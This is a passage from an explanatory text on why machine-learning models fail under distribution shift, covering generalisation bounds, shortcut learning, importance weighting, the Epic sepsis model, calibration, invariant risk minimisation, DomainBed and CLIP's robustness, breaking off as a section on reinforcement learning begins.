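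The argument for inspection would apply equally to a small program with 500 rules, so a failure to become generally intelligent does not refute it. But inspection has limits, because a reader can find every step of an argument reasonable even when the conclusion is wrong. Cyc's premises are true only by default, and Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of them can lead to errors. Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain holds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it holds 90 per cent of the time.

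Inspection is also much better at exposing a wrong rule than a missing one. XCON's experts could trace a bad configuration to the rule that caused it, but they recognized it as bad because they knew what a good one looked like. MYCIN could explain its reasoning to the physician, but for the cholera patient, the explanation would have led correctly from the bacterium to tetracycline without mentioning fluid loss.

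## Why models trained on examples fail on shifted data

Hand-written rules fail in cases their authors left out. A supervised model learns from examples instead, so confidence in it has to come from statistics. If it made few mistakes on a large sample of examples, it should make few on new ones, but only if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old.

### Where the guarantee comes from

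Suppose a finished parcel sorter puts a share e of all parcels in the wrong bin. Engineers cannot observe e directly, so they try the sorter on n photographs that played no part in its training and record the share of mistakes, ê. If each photograph is an independent random draw from the stream of parcels, ê will be close to e, for the same reason that a large random poll comes close to an election result. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise:

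P( |ê − e| > t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

With 10,000 photographs, the chance of being off by more than 2 percentage points is below 0.1 per cent.

Training error is less reliable than test error, because training picks a classifier that does well on those same examples. The guarantee therefore has to cover every candidate that training could have picked. With N candidates, the chance that at least one has a training error more than t away from its true error is at most N times the figure above. For a million candidates, 10,000 photographs and a margin of 3 points, that comes to about 3 per cent. So with 97 per cent probability, the chosen classifier's true error is within 3 points of its training error. A neural network has far too many possible settings for this count to work, so theorists replace N with finer measures of a model's flexibility.

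Both calculations assume that the photographs come from the stream of parcels the sorter will handle. If they come from last year's parcels, a larger sample makes ê a more precise estimate of last year's error rate, but doesn't correct for any difference between that rate and the current one.

### How much a shift can cost

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on how far the error can rise. They call the training conditions the source, S, and the conditions of use the target, T. For a problem with two classes, every candidate classifier h satisfies

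ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

where ε_T(h) is the error rate of h in the target, and the terms on the right are:

- ε_S(h), its error rate in the source, which training tries to make small.
- ½ · d(S, T), half the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two candidates, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the source and in the target. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair produces.
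- λ, the lowest total of source error and target error that any single candidate achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the candidate that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of the divergence, this rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence. When two classifiers disagree on an example in a two-class problem, one of them is wrong, so the rate at which h and h* disagree in the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

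Engineers can estimate the divergence without any labels. They train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it mistakes a share a of the source inputs for target inputs, and a share b the other way round, half the divergence is about 1 − a − b. Perfect separation gives 1, which makes the bound useless, and guessing gives 0. Strictly, the second classifier has to take the form "these two candidates disagree", and finding the best one is usually too much computation, so in practice the result is an approximation. Estimating from m unlabelled inputs on each side also adds a term for sampling error,

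4 · √( (2D · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of candidates is, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. This term shrinks towards zero as m grows.

λ depends on the right answers in the target, so it cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone. When the warehouse raises its limit for flat packets from 3 to 5 centimetres, λ is large because no single rule suits both limits. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that in such a case we cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training only on the source. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for changed answers and changed inputs. Both terms are zero when the distributions match, and only the usual error from learning from a finite sample remains.

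Adding a few labelled examples from the target to the training data helps. If training gives weight α to the error on the target examples and 1 − α to the error on the old ones, the contribution of the shift shrinks to (1 − α) · (½d + λ). However, a larger α also makes training rely more on a small sample.

The bound is an upper limit on error, so a model's actual error may be much lower. It also assumes the target data are fixed, which is wrong for a model whose actions affect the data it receives next.

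### A shortcut, worked through

Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. It can use two clues. The animal's shape indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time everywhere. The background, pasture or sand, indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time in the training photographs but only 10 per cent of the time in use, perhaps because the users photograph cows on beaches and camels in green zoo enclosures. Within each class, the two clues err independently. Out of 1,000 photographs:

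| Clues | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 90 |
| Only the shape is right | 45 | 810 |
| Only the background is right | 95 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 90 |

When the background and the shape agree, there is only one sensible answer. They conflict in 140 of the training photographs, and the background is right in 95 of these, or 68 per cent. The best classifier on the training data therefore always follows the background and ignores the shape. It is right 95 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent of the time in use. A classifier that followed the shape would be right 90 per cent of the time in both, but it would rank lower on the training objective.

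More photographs of the same kind would not help, since these proportions already hold for an unlimited supply. A test set drawn from the same source would not reveal the problem either, because the model would score 95 per cent there too.

The bound is high in this case, and close to the actual error. If the only two candidates are "follow the shape" and "follow the background", they disagree on 14 per cent of photographs in training and 82 per cent in use, so half the divergence is 0.68. Following the shape has the lower total error, 0.10 in training plus 0.10 in use, so λ is 0.20. The background classifier's source error is 0.05, so the bound on its target error is 0.05 + 0.68 + 0.20 = 0.93, compared with an actual target error of 0.90.

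Real data contain shortcuts of this kind. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes models that classify celebrity portraits as blond or not blond. In the training portraits, most blond people are women and most dark-haired people are men. Models trained in the ordinary way tend to classify blond men as not blond, and with high confidence. The Waterbirds dataset places waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, and models do worst on waterbirds on land, which are rare.

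### Importance weighting and its limits

If engineers know how the inputs have changed, they can try to make the old examples resemble the new conditions. Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

so that inputs which are more common in use count for more. The Christmas correction for parcels weighted examples by their label, whereas this method weights them by their input.

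Suppose a road camera's model has 10,000 training images, of which 1 per cent show night scenes, but half the images in use do. Each of the 100 night images gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the 9,900 day images gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. Night and day now count equally, as they should, but the estimate has become much noisier. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

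(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / (100 · 50² + 9,900 · 0.505²) ≈ 396

If the model's error rate is 10 per cent, the standard error of the estimate is 0.3 points with 10,000 ordinary examples, but 1.5 points with an effective sample size of 396. Half the weighted average depends on just 100 night images, so chance differences among them cause most of the uncertainty. Adding another hundred night images would nearly double the effective sample size, while adding a million day images would leave it just below 400.

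If the training set has no night images, p_train(x) is zero for every night scene, and there are no night examples to reweight. The model's behaviour at night then depends on how it happens to generalise from day scenes.

Weighting also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. In the cow and camel example, photographs with conflicting clues rise from 14 to 82 per cent, so each gets a weight of about 5.9. In the training data, the background is right in 95 of every 140 of these photographs. Giving them all the same weight does not change that proportion, so the best classifier on the weighted data still follows the background.

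Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that even an unchanged link between inputs and answers is not enough for a model to succeed on shifted data. In a parcel version of their counterexample, the candidate classifiers can use only a parcel's weight, with a single cut-off between fragile and not fragile. All the training parcels weigh an odd number of grams and are not fragile. The parcels met in use are spread over the same range of weights, but all weigh an even number of grams and are fragile. The right answer for any given weight never changes, and the two sets look almost identical to classifiers with a single cut-off. Yet a classifier that calls every parcel "not fragile" makes no mistakes in training and gets every parcel wrong in use. In the bound, the source error and the divergence are close to zero, and λ is close to 1.

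The same paper shows that two tasks can look identical in the available data even though weighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. Telling which task one has requires some labels from the new conditions. Methods that change the training procedure to discourage shortcuts have not solved the problem either. Yu and colleagues report that none has shown a significant improvement over simply minimizing the average loss.

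### Testing ImageNet classifiers on new photographs

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and for about a decade researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on its test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected candidate images uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time as the originals. They then hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform to check the labels using the same instructions, and kept 10,000 images.

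Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models. The most accurate model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. AlexNet, which started the field's turn to deep learning in 2012, dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance in drawing the images could account for only about one percentage point in a sample of that size. The second explanation was that years of tuning had fitted the models to the particular images in the old test set. If so, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost most of their advantage on the new images. But the ranking hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation was that the images themselves differed. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy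 returned almost exactly to its original level.

Much of this difference came from a flaw in the matching. The new images were supposed to be as clear as the old ones, judged by selection frequency, the share of workers who agree that an image shows its class. With only a few workers per image, some unclear images get a high share by luck, so a set chosen by this measure is harder than it appears. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the frequencies again, corrected for the bias, and estimated in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy depends on small choices in how people select images, but much weaker evidence that the models of 2018 failed on new photographs as clear as the old ones.

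### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for health records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

The usual measure of a model that predicts disease is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. In a 2021 study of 38,455 hospitalizations at their own hospital, University of Michigan researchers found 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of hospitalizations and still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the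 patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

A change of patients explains only part of the gap. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), reports that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one health authorities use and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input. An antibiotic order predicts a sepsis bill very well but is worthless as a warning because the doctor has already acted, so this shortcut was bound to fail once someone tested whether the model could warn doctors before they acted, as hospitals needed it to.

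Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected 22 outside tests of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They compared the pooled results with the company's own figures:

| What the model predicts | AUROC, Epic | AUROC, outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
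| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The losses range from almost nothing to 0.15, so a developer's own figure is a poor guide to how much a model will lose elsewhere. Some of the outside tests covered only special groups, such as cancer patients, where the shift was unusually large. But results also vary widely between ordinary hospitals, which the averages don't show. Across nine hospitals in a single network, the same sepsis model scored from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

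In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and its training labels, and all four systems had tuned the new version, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the tuning.

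The second version still performs differently across hospital systems. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could use 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. Even at the right threshold, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not have sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the first version.

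The definition of sepsis still matters. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, after training it on local data from the year before. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions they used. They saw no decline over almost six months. When they counted only the scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75.

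### Whether models signal their failures

A classifier returns one of its classes for any input, so its mistakes are more like MYCIN's cholera recommendation than MYCIN's "unrecognized response". But it also attaches a probability to each answer. If that probability fell whenever an input differed from the training data, users could refer the doubtful cases to a person.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

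A model that is well calibrated in training can be badly calibrated elsewhere. The model for cows and camels would learn to be 99.4 per cent confident when its clues agree and 68 per cent confident when they conflict, and both figures would exactly match its accuracy in training. In use, its average confidence would be 74 per cent and its accuracy 10 per cent, a calibration error of 0.64.

Older studies found that neural networks were generally overconfident, and more so under distribution shift. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer and three older image models on ImageNet and on 97 shifted versions of it, most made by adding blur, fog, noise or similar damage at five levels of severity. Unlike the networks in the older studies, the newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 per cent of the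 time with a calibration error of 0.094, so its average confidence was roughly 77 per cent. On re-collected ImageNet images, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

The improvement comes from two errors that partly cancel. A shift lowers a model's accuracy more than its confidence, which makes an overconfident model more overconfident but brings an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. The newer models still make more mistakes on damaged images, but their confidence is a better guide to how many they make.

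Recalibrating a finished model can make its confidence less reliable on shifted data. Engineers often recalibrate by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on held-out data from the original distribution. For ConvNeXt, a newer image model, this cut calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016. But it also removes the underconfidence that helped offset overconfidence on damaged images. For EVA, another newer model, recalibration raised the error by 0.034 on the most severely damaged images.

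The good results did not carry over to medical images. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 images of skin lesions and then damaged the test images, calibration error again grew along with the number of mistakes, in both newer and older designs. The researchers suspect that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge collections of similar pictures, not from the design of the networks.

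Confidence may still help with the more modest task of estimating a model's accuracy on a batch of new, unlabelled data. Yu and colleagues tested ten estimation methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. One method sets a confidence threshold on familiar data so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy, then uses the share above it in the new data as the estimate. Another measures how often different models agree. The researchers scored how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the exact reverse.

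| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Re-collected ImageNet images | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of sick women | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The methods work well on damaged or re-collected photographs but fail on the last three datasets, where the training data contain a strong shortcut. Models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes with the same confidence, so neither their confidence nor their agreement reveals the mistakes. One of the other methods scored −0.96 on the waterbirds dataset, meaning it ranked the worst models as the best. When Yu and colleagues split a different dataset into groups that no shortcut separated, the methods they tried mostly kept working.

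Labelled cases from the new setting are a more reliable guide to a model's accuracy than the model's own confidence. With 400 randomly chosen cases, the measured accuracy will be within about 5 percentage points of the truth 95 per cent of the time. Far more cases are needed for rare conditions. Sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of the visits that Wong and colleagues studied, so a sample of 400 would contain about 13 with sepsis, too few to measure what share of them the model misses.

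## How far broader training data helps

The cow and camel classifier failed because the background was a better clue than the shape in its training photographs. Developers can change that by varying the backgrounds. Suppose that in a share p of the training photographs the background has nothing to do with the animal, for instance because someone pasted cows and camels onto randomly chosen landscapes. In these photographs the background indicates the right class half the time, so its reliability over the whole training set is

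0.95 · (1 − p) + 0.5 · p = 0.95 − 0.45p

The shape is still right 90 per cent of the time. The shape and the background are equally reliable when p is 0.05/0.45, or about 11 per cent. If p is lower, the classifier that does best on the training data uses the background and scores 10 per cent in use. It uses the shape once p is higher, and then scores 90 per cent everywhere.

This is why varied data can help more than additional data of the same kind. If developers have 1,000 of the original photographs, adding about 130 with random backgrounds makes the model switch to using the shape, which no number of photographs like the originals could do. But the switch lowers accuracy on a test set from the original source from 95 to 90 per cent, so developers who check nothing else would reject the better model.

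The variety has to break the link between the shortcut and the class. Adding rarer breeds of camel, all photographed in the desert, would leave the background as reliable a clue as before. More variety is needed when the real clue is weaker. If the shape were right only 80 per cent of the time, the threshold would be a third of the data. Real models combine many clues, so they probably change more gradually. Their developers also may not know which clue to vary. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) describes a tool that automatically searches a dataset for such imbalances. In ImageNet, about 75 per cent of the images of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15 per cent an underwater scene.

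### Learning only the stable relationships

Some training methods try to discard shortcuts that nobody has identified, using the fact that a shortcut's reliability often varies from place to place. Suppose half the original photographs come from a country where the background is right 98 per cent of the time, and half from one where it is right 92 per cent of the time. The background is still right 95 per cent of the time overall, as before, but separating the photographs by country shows that its reliability varies while the shape's stays at 90 per cent.

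Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training objective, known as IRM. They divide the model into a representation Φ, which turns a photograph into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. Each source of data is an environment e, and Rₑ is the average loss there. Training has to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), provided that in every environment no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

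A representation that keeps only the background breaks this condition, because no single classifier built on it is best in both countries. The best classifier would be 98 per cent confident in one country and 92 per cent in the other. A representation that keeps only the shape satisfies the condition.

The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice the researchers replace it with a penalty:

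Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + k · (slope of Rₑ as the model's outputs are scaled up or down)² ]

The slope is zero in an environment where making the model more or less confident would not reduce the loss. A model that relies on the background is underconfident in one country and overconfident in the other, so it incurs a penalty in both. The constant k sets how much accuracy training can sacrifice for stability.

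Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which has the same structure as the cow and camel example. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They gave a random quarter of the images the wrong label, so the digit's shape predicts the label only 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour predicts the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test environment.

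| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) prevented most of the loss in accuracy, even though nobody had specified that colour was the problem. Developers who already know that a model may use colour as a shortcut get better results by removing it from the images.

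Colored MNIST has two training environments and only one unreliable clue, but real photographs have many unreliable clues, including background, lighting, camera and season. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that when the clues combine linearly, IRM finds the right classifier only if there are more environments than unreliable clues. Each new environment rules out roughly one combination of unreliable clues. With too few environments, some combination looks stable in all of them, and a classifier that uses only that combination can have a lower training loss than the ideal one.

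For non-linear models, "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that some classifiers nearly satisfy the IRM objective and match the ideal classifier on the training data, but fall back on shortcuts in a sufficiently different environment. If the correlation between the shortcuts and the labels is reversed there, accuracy is close to zero. The theorem shows that the objective allows such a classifier, but not that training will produce one.

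### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with IRM and seven other methods under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same things. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings for every method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

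Ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent on the held-out domains. IRM averaged 66.0 per cent, and the best method, CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains, averaged 67.2. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where the researchers made that comparison. They suspect this came from a larger network, careful tuning, and data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the training images.

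The results also depended on how the settings were chosen. When the researchers chose them by accuracy on spare images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 per cent on Colored MNIST and ordinary training 52.0. (These are averages with each of the three environments held out in turn, so they differ from the figures above.) When they chose the settings by accuracy on images from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. Colour predicts the label well in the training domains, so selecting for accuracy there favours models that use it. Developers preparing for unknown conditions have no images from the test domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept results that rely on them as a valid benchmark.

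They do not conclude that the other methods can never work. Each method assumes that a particular relationship stays stable, and nobody can test that assumption in advance. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the poor results may also arise because adding a stability penalty to the loss raises ordinary training error so much that accuracy falls on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Its own method minimizes the penalty only among models whose ordinary loss is already as low as training can make it, and its experiments support this explanation. The same problem may have happened in DomainBed, where IRM scored 35.7 per cent on the largest dataset, DomainNet, and ordinary training scored 41.2. That gap accounts for most of the difference between their averages. Yu and colleagues' verdict on such methods shows that little had changed by 2025.

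### Measuring robustness against ordinary accuracy

A model may do better on shifted data because it is more accurate in general, rather than because it copes better with the shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separated these two effects by testing 204 ImageNet models. For the 78 models with standard training, accuracy on the ordinary test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the re-collected ImageNet photographs. The two accuracies fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The researchers first converted each accuracy a to log(a/(1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100 per cent and improves the fit.

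Effective robustness is a model's height above this line:

ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from ordinary accuracy

For example, a line through the results of AlexNet and the best model in Recht and colleagues' experiment predicts that a model scoring 75 per cent on the old images will score about 63 per cent on the new ones. If that model actually scores 66 per cent on the new images, its effective robustness is 3 points. A model that scores 80 per cent on the old images and 69 per cent on the new ones gets more of the new images right, but its effective robustness is about zero.

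High effective robustness is no use if a method lowers accuracy on both the original and the shifted data. Taori and colleagues found an example in models trained to resist tiny changes to an image's pixels, chosen to cause errors. On a test of consistency across neighbouring video frames, these models averaged 6.7 points above the line. But for ResNet-50, a common network design, such training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average.

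Most methods intended to make models robust had no effect on their robustness to naturally occurring shifts. Robustness to artificial blur or noise poorly predicted robustness on real photographs. Training on more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and its effect was small and uneven. A model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points higher on shifted images than its standard test accuracy predicted, and models trained on a billion Instagram images scored 1.5 points higher than predicted. Another model, trained on 300 million images, over 200 times as many as in the standard ImageNet training set, scored 0.2 points lower than predicted.

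The line is an observed pattern with known exceptions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar patterns in satellite images and wildlife photographs, whatever the model's design, amount of training data or length of training. The relation was weaker for some artificially damaged images and for a collection of tissue images. It can also reverse, as it does for the cow and camel classifiers.

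Results also depend on how robustness is defined. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) studied small image models that learned to copy which parts of an image another model uses. It defines "effective robustness" as accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on ordinary data, and by that measure longer training made the models more robust. Longer training made them less robust when robustness was measured as distance from the line that relates ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy across models.

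### Why CLIP stood out

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, was far above the line. Its image network and text network were trained together on 400 million captioned images from the web. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists for an image and its caption more similar than those for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, a user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and CLIP picks the phrase whose list is closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet photographs.

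*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that the model shrank the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and on shifted ones by up to 75 per cent, averaged over seven natural shifts. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes a large version of CLIP as about as robust as people on many of these tests, though with some loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

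CLIP differed from earlier models in its captions, its training objective and its data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated these factors by training CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same ImageNet photographs, with captions for the CLIP-style models. Both kinds of model fell close to the same line, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. The data must therefore be the main cause of CLIP's robustness, although captions may still make some difference.

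This did not explain why the data helped. CLIP might have learned features that work on unfamiliar kinds of image. Or its training data might have already included the supposedly unfamiliar kinds, since images collected from the whole web include sketches, cartoons and paintings as well as photographs.

### Removing similar images, then whole styles

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second explanation on LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, compared with 0.04 per cent for ImageNet's training data. CLIP classified 35 per cent of sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing similar, and up to 69 per cent when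 it contained a duplicate.

A sketch with no close match may also be harder to recognize, so the researchers ran an experiment. They removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training photographs. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. They then trained CLIP from scratch on the remaining collection, which was no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

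Deleting 8.3 million images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14 per cent on the sketches, so the deleted images accounted for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage over that classifier.

But this procedure deleted only images that resembled a particular test sketch. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, it deleted similar dog sketches but could keep sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) therefore removed the whole style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions, a category that includes sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures. They trained classifiers on these labels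 and, using strict thresholds, obtained 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets. The table gives CLIP's average accuracy after training on different sets of 57 million images.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
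| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none. The second row is the best evidence that the renditions themselves matter, because the random images also include many ambiguous ones. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would remove it.

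The two studies are consistent, because the collection that the researchers had pruned in 2023 still contained more than 11 million renditions, at least 6.4 per cent of its images. CLIP needed many images in a style similar to the test sketches, but not near-copies of them. Its high scores on sketches were therefore mostly in-distribution performance, although ImageNet classifiers face a real distribution shift on the same test.

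This does not explain all of CLIP's robustness. On unfamiliar natural photographs, such as those of objects in unusual positions, CLIP trained only on natural images was as far above the line as CLIP trained on LAION. CLIP also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them as the number of natural images in the training set increased.

### Which mixtures help

If CLIP can learn to recognize a sketched dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, developers do not need training images of every object in every style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by varying the combinations of styles and classes in training sets of comparable size. They always tested on sketches of the same classes, and only the last training set in the table contained sketches of those classes.

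| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside the possible answers | 27.1% |
| Clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of classes outside the possible answers | 36.9% |
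| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

Other styles helped even when the training set had no sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects brought the total gain to 17 points, out of the 25 between the first and last rows. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this kind of recombination explains why CLIP lost so little in the 2023 experiment.

Broader data can remove one misleading link but introduce another, which is probably why adding sketches of competing classes did not help. If all the training sketches show cats, horses or cars, and these are among the possible answers, a model can learn that any sketch must be one of them and then misclassify a sketched dog.

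Recombination failed almost completely on Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles. When trained on other styles as well, CLIP recognized 50.7 per cent of doodles from classes that appeared as doodles in its training data, but only 1.7 per cent of doodles from other classes. Removing the style's name from the captions did not help. The researchers found that the network's processing of doodles had less in common with its processing of other styles, so what it learned from photographs of an object did not carry over to doodles of it.

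Kempf and colleagues' collections had at most about 10 million images, far fewer than OpenAI's, but the pattern held across three sources of natural images and several network designs. Training on images in more varied styles also made ordinary classifiers more robust. CLIP-style models were still more robust than these classifiers, possibly because captions contain more information than class labels.

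When the training data lacks the style that users need, the easiest remedy may be to collect a few labelled examples, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark about classifying cartoons. The original model can still supply useful features. In *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) took an image model trained on a large version of ImageNet, left its weights unchanged, and trained simple classifiers on the outputs of its different layers, using labelled images from new datasets. The more the new images differed from the training images, the further the final layers fell behind the middle ones. Developers who adapt a model this way may therefore get better results from a middle layer than from the last.

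## Reinforcement learning in environments it was not trained on

An RL agent collects its own training data by acting, whereas the developers of an image classifier choose its training images and can add sketches or unusual backgrounds. The situations an agent encounters depend on the environment its developers built and on its policy at the time, so a high reward in training is evidence of skill only in those situations.

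### How training leaves gaps

Many RL algorithms, including the widely used PPO, repeatedly move the policy's weights in roughly this direction:

E[ A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s) ]

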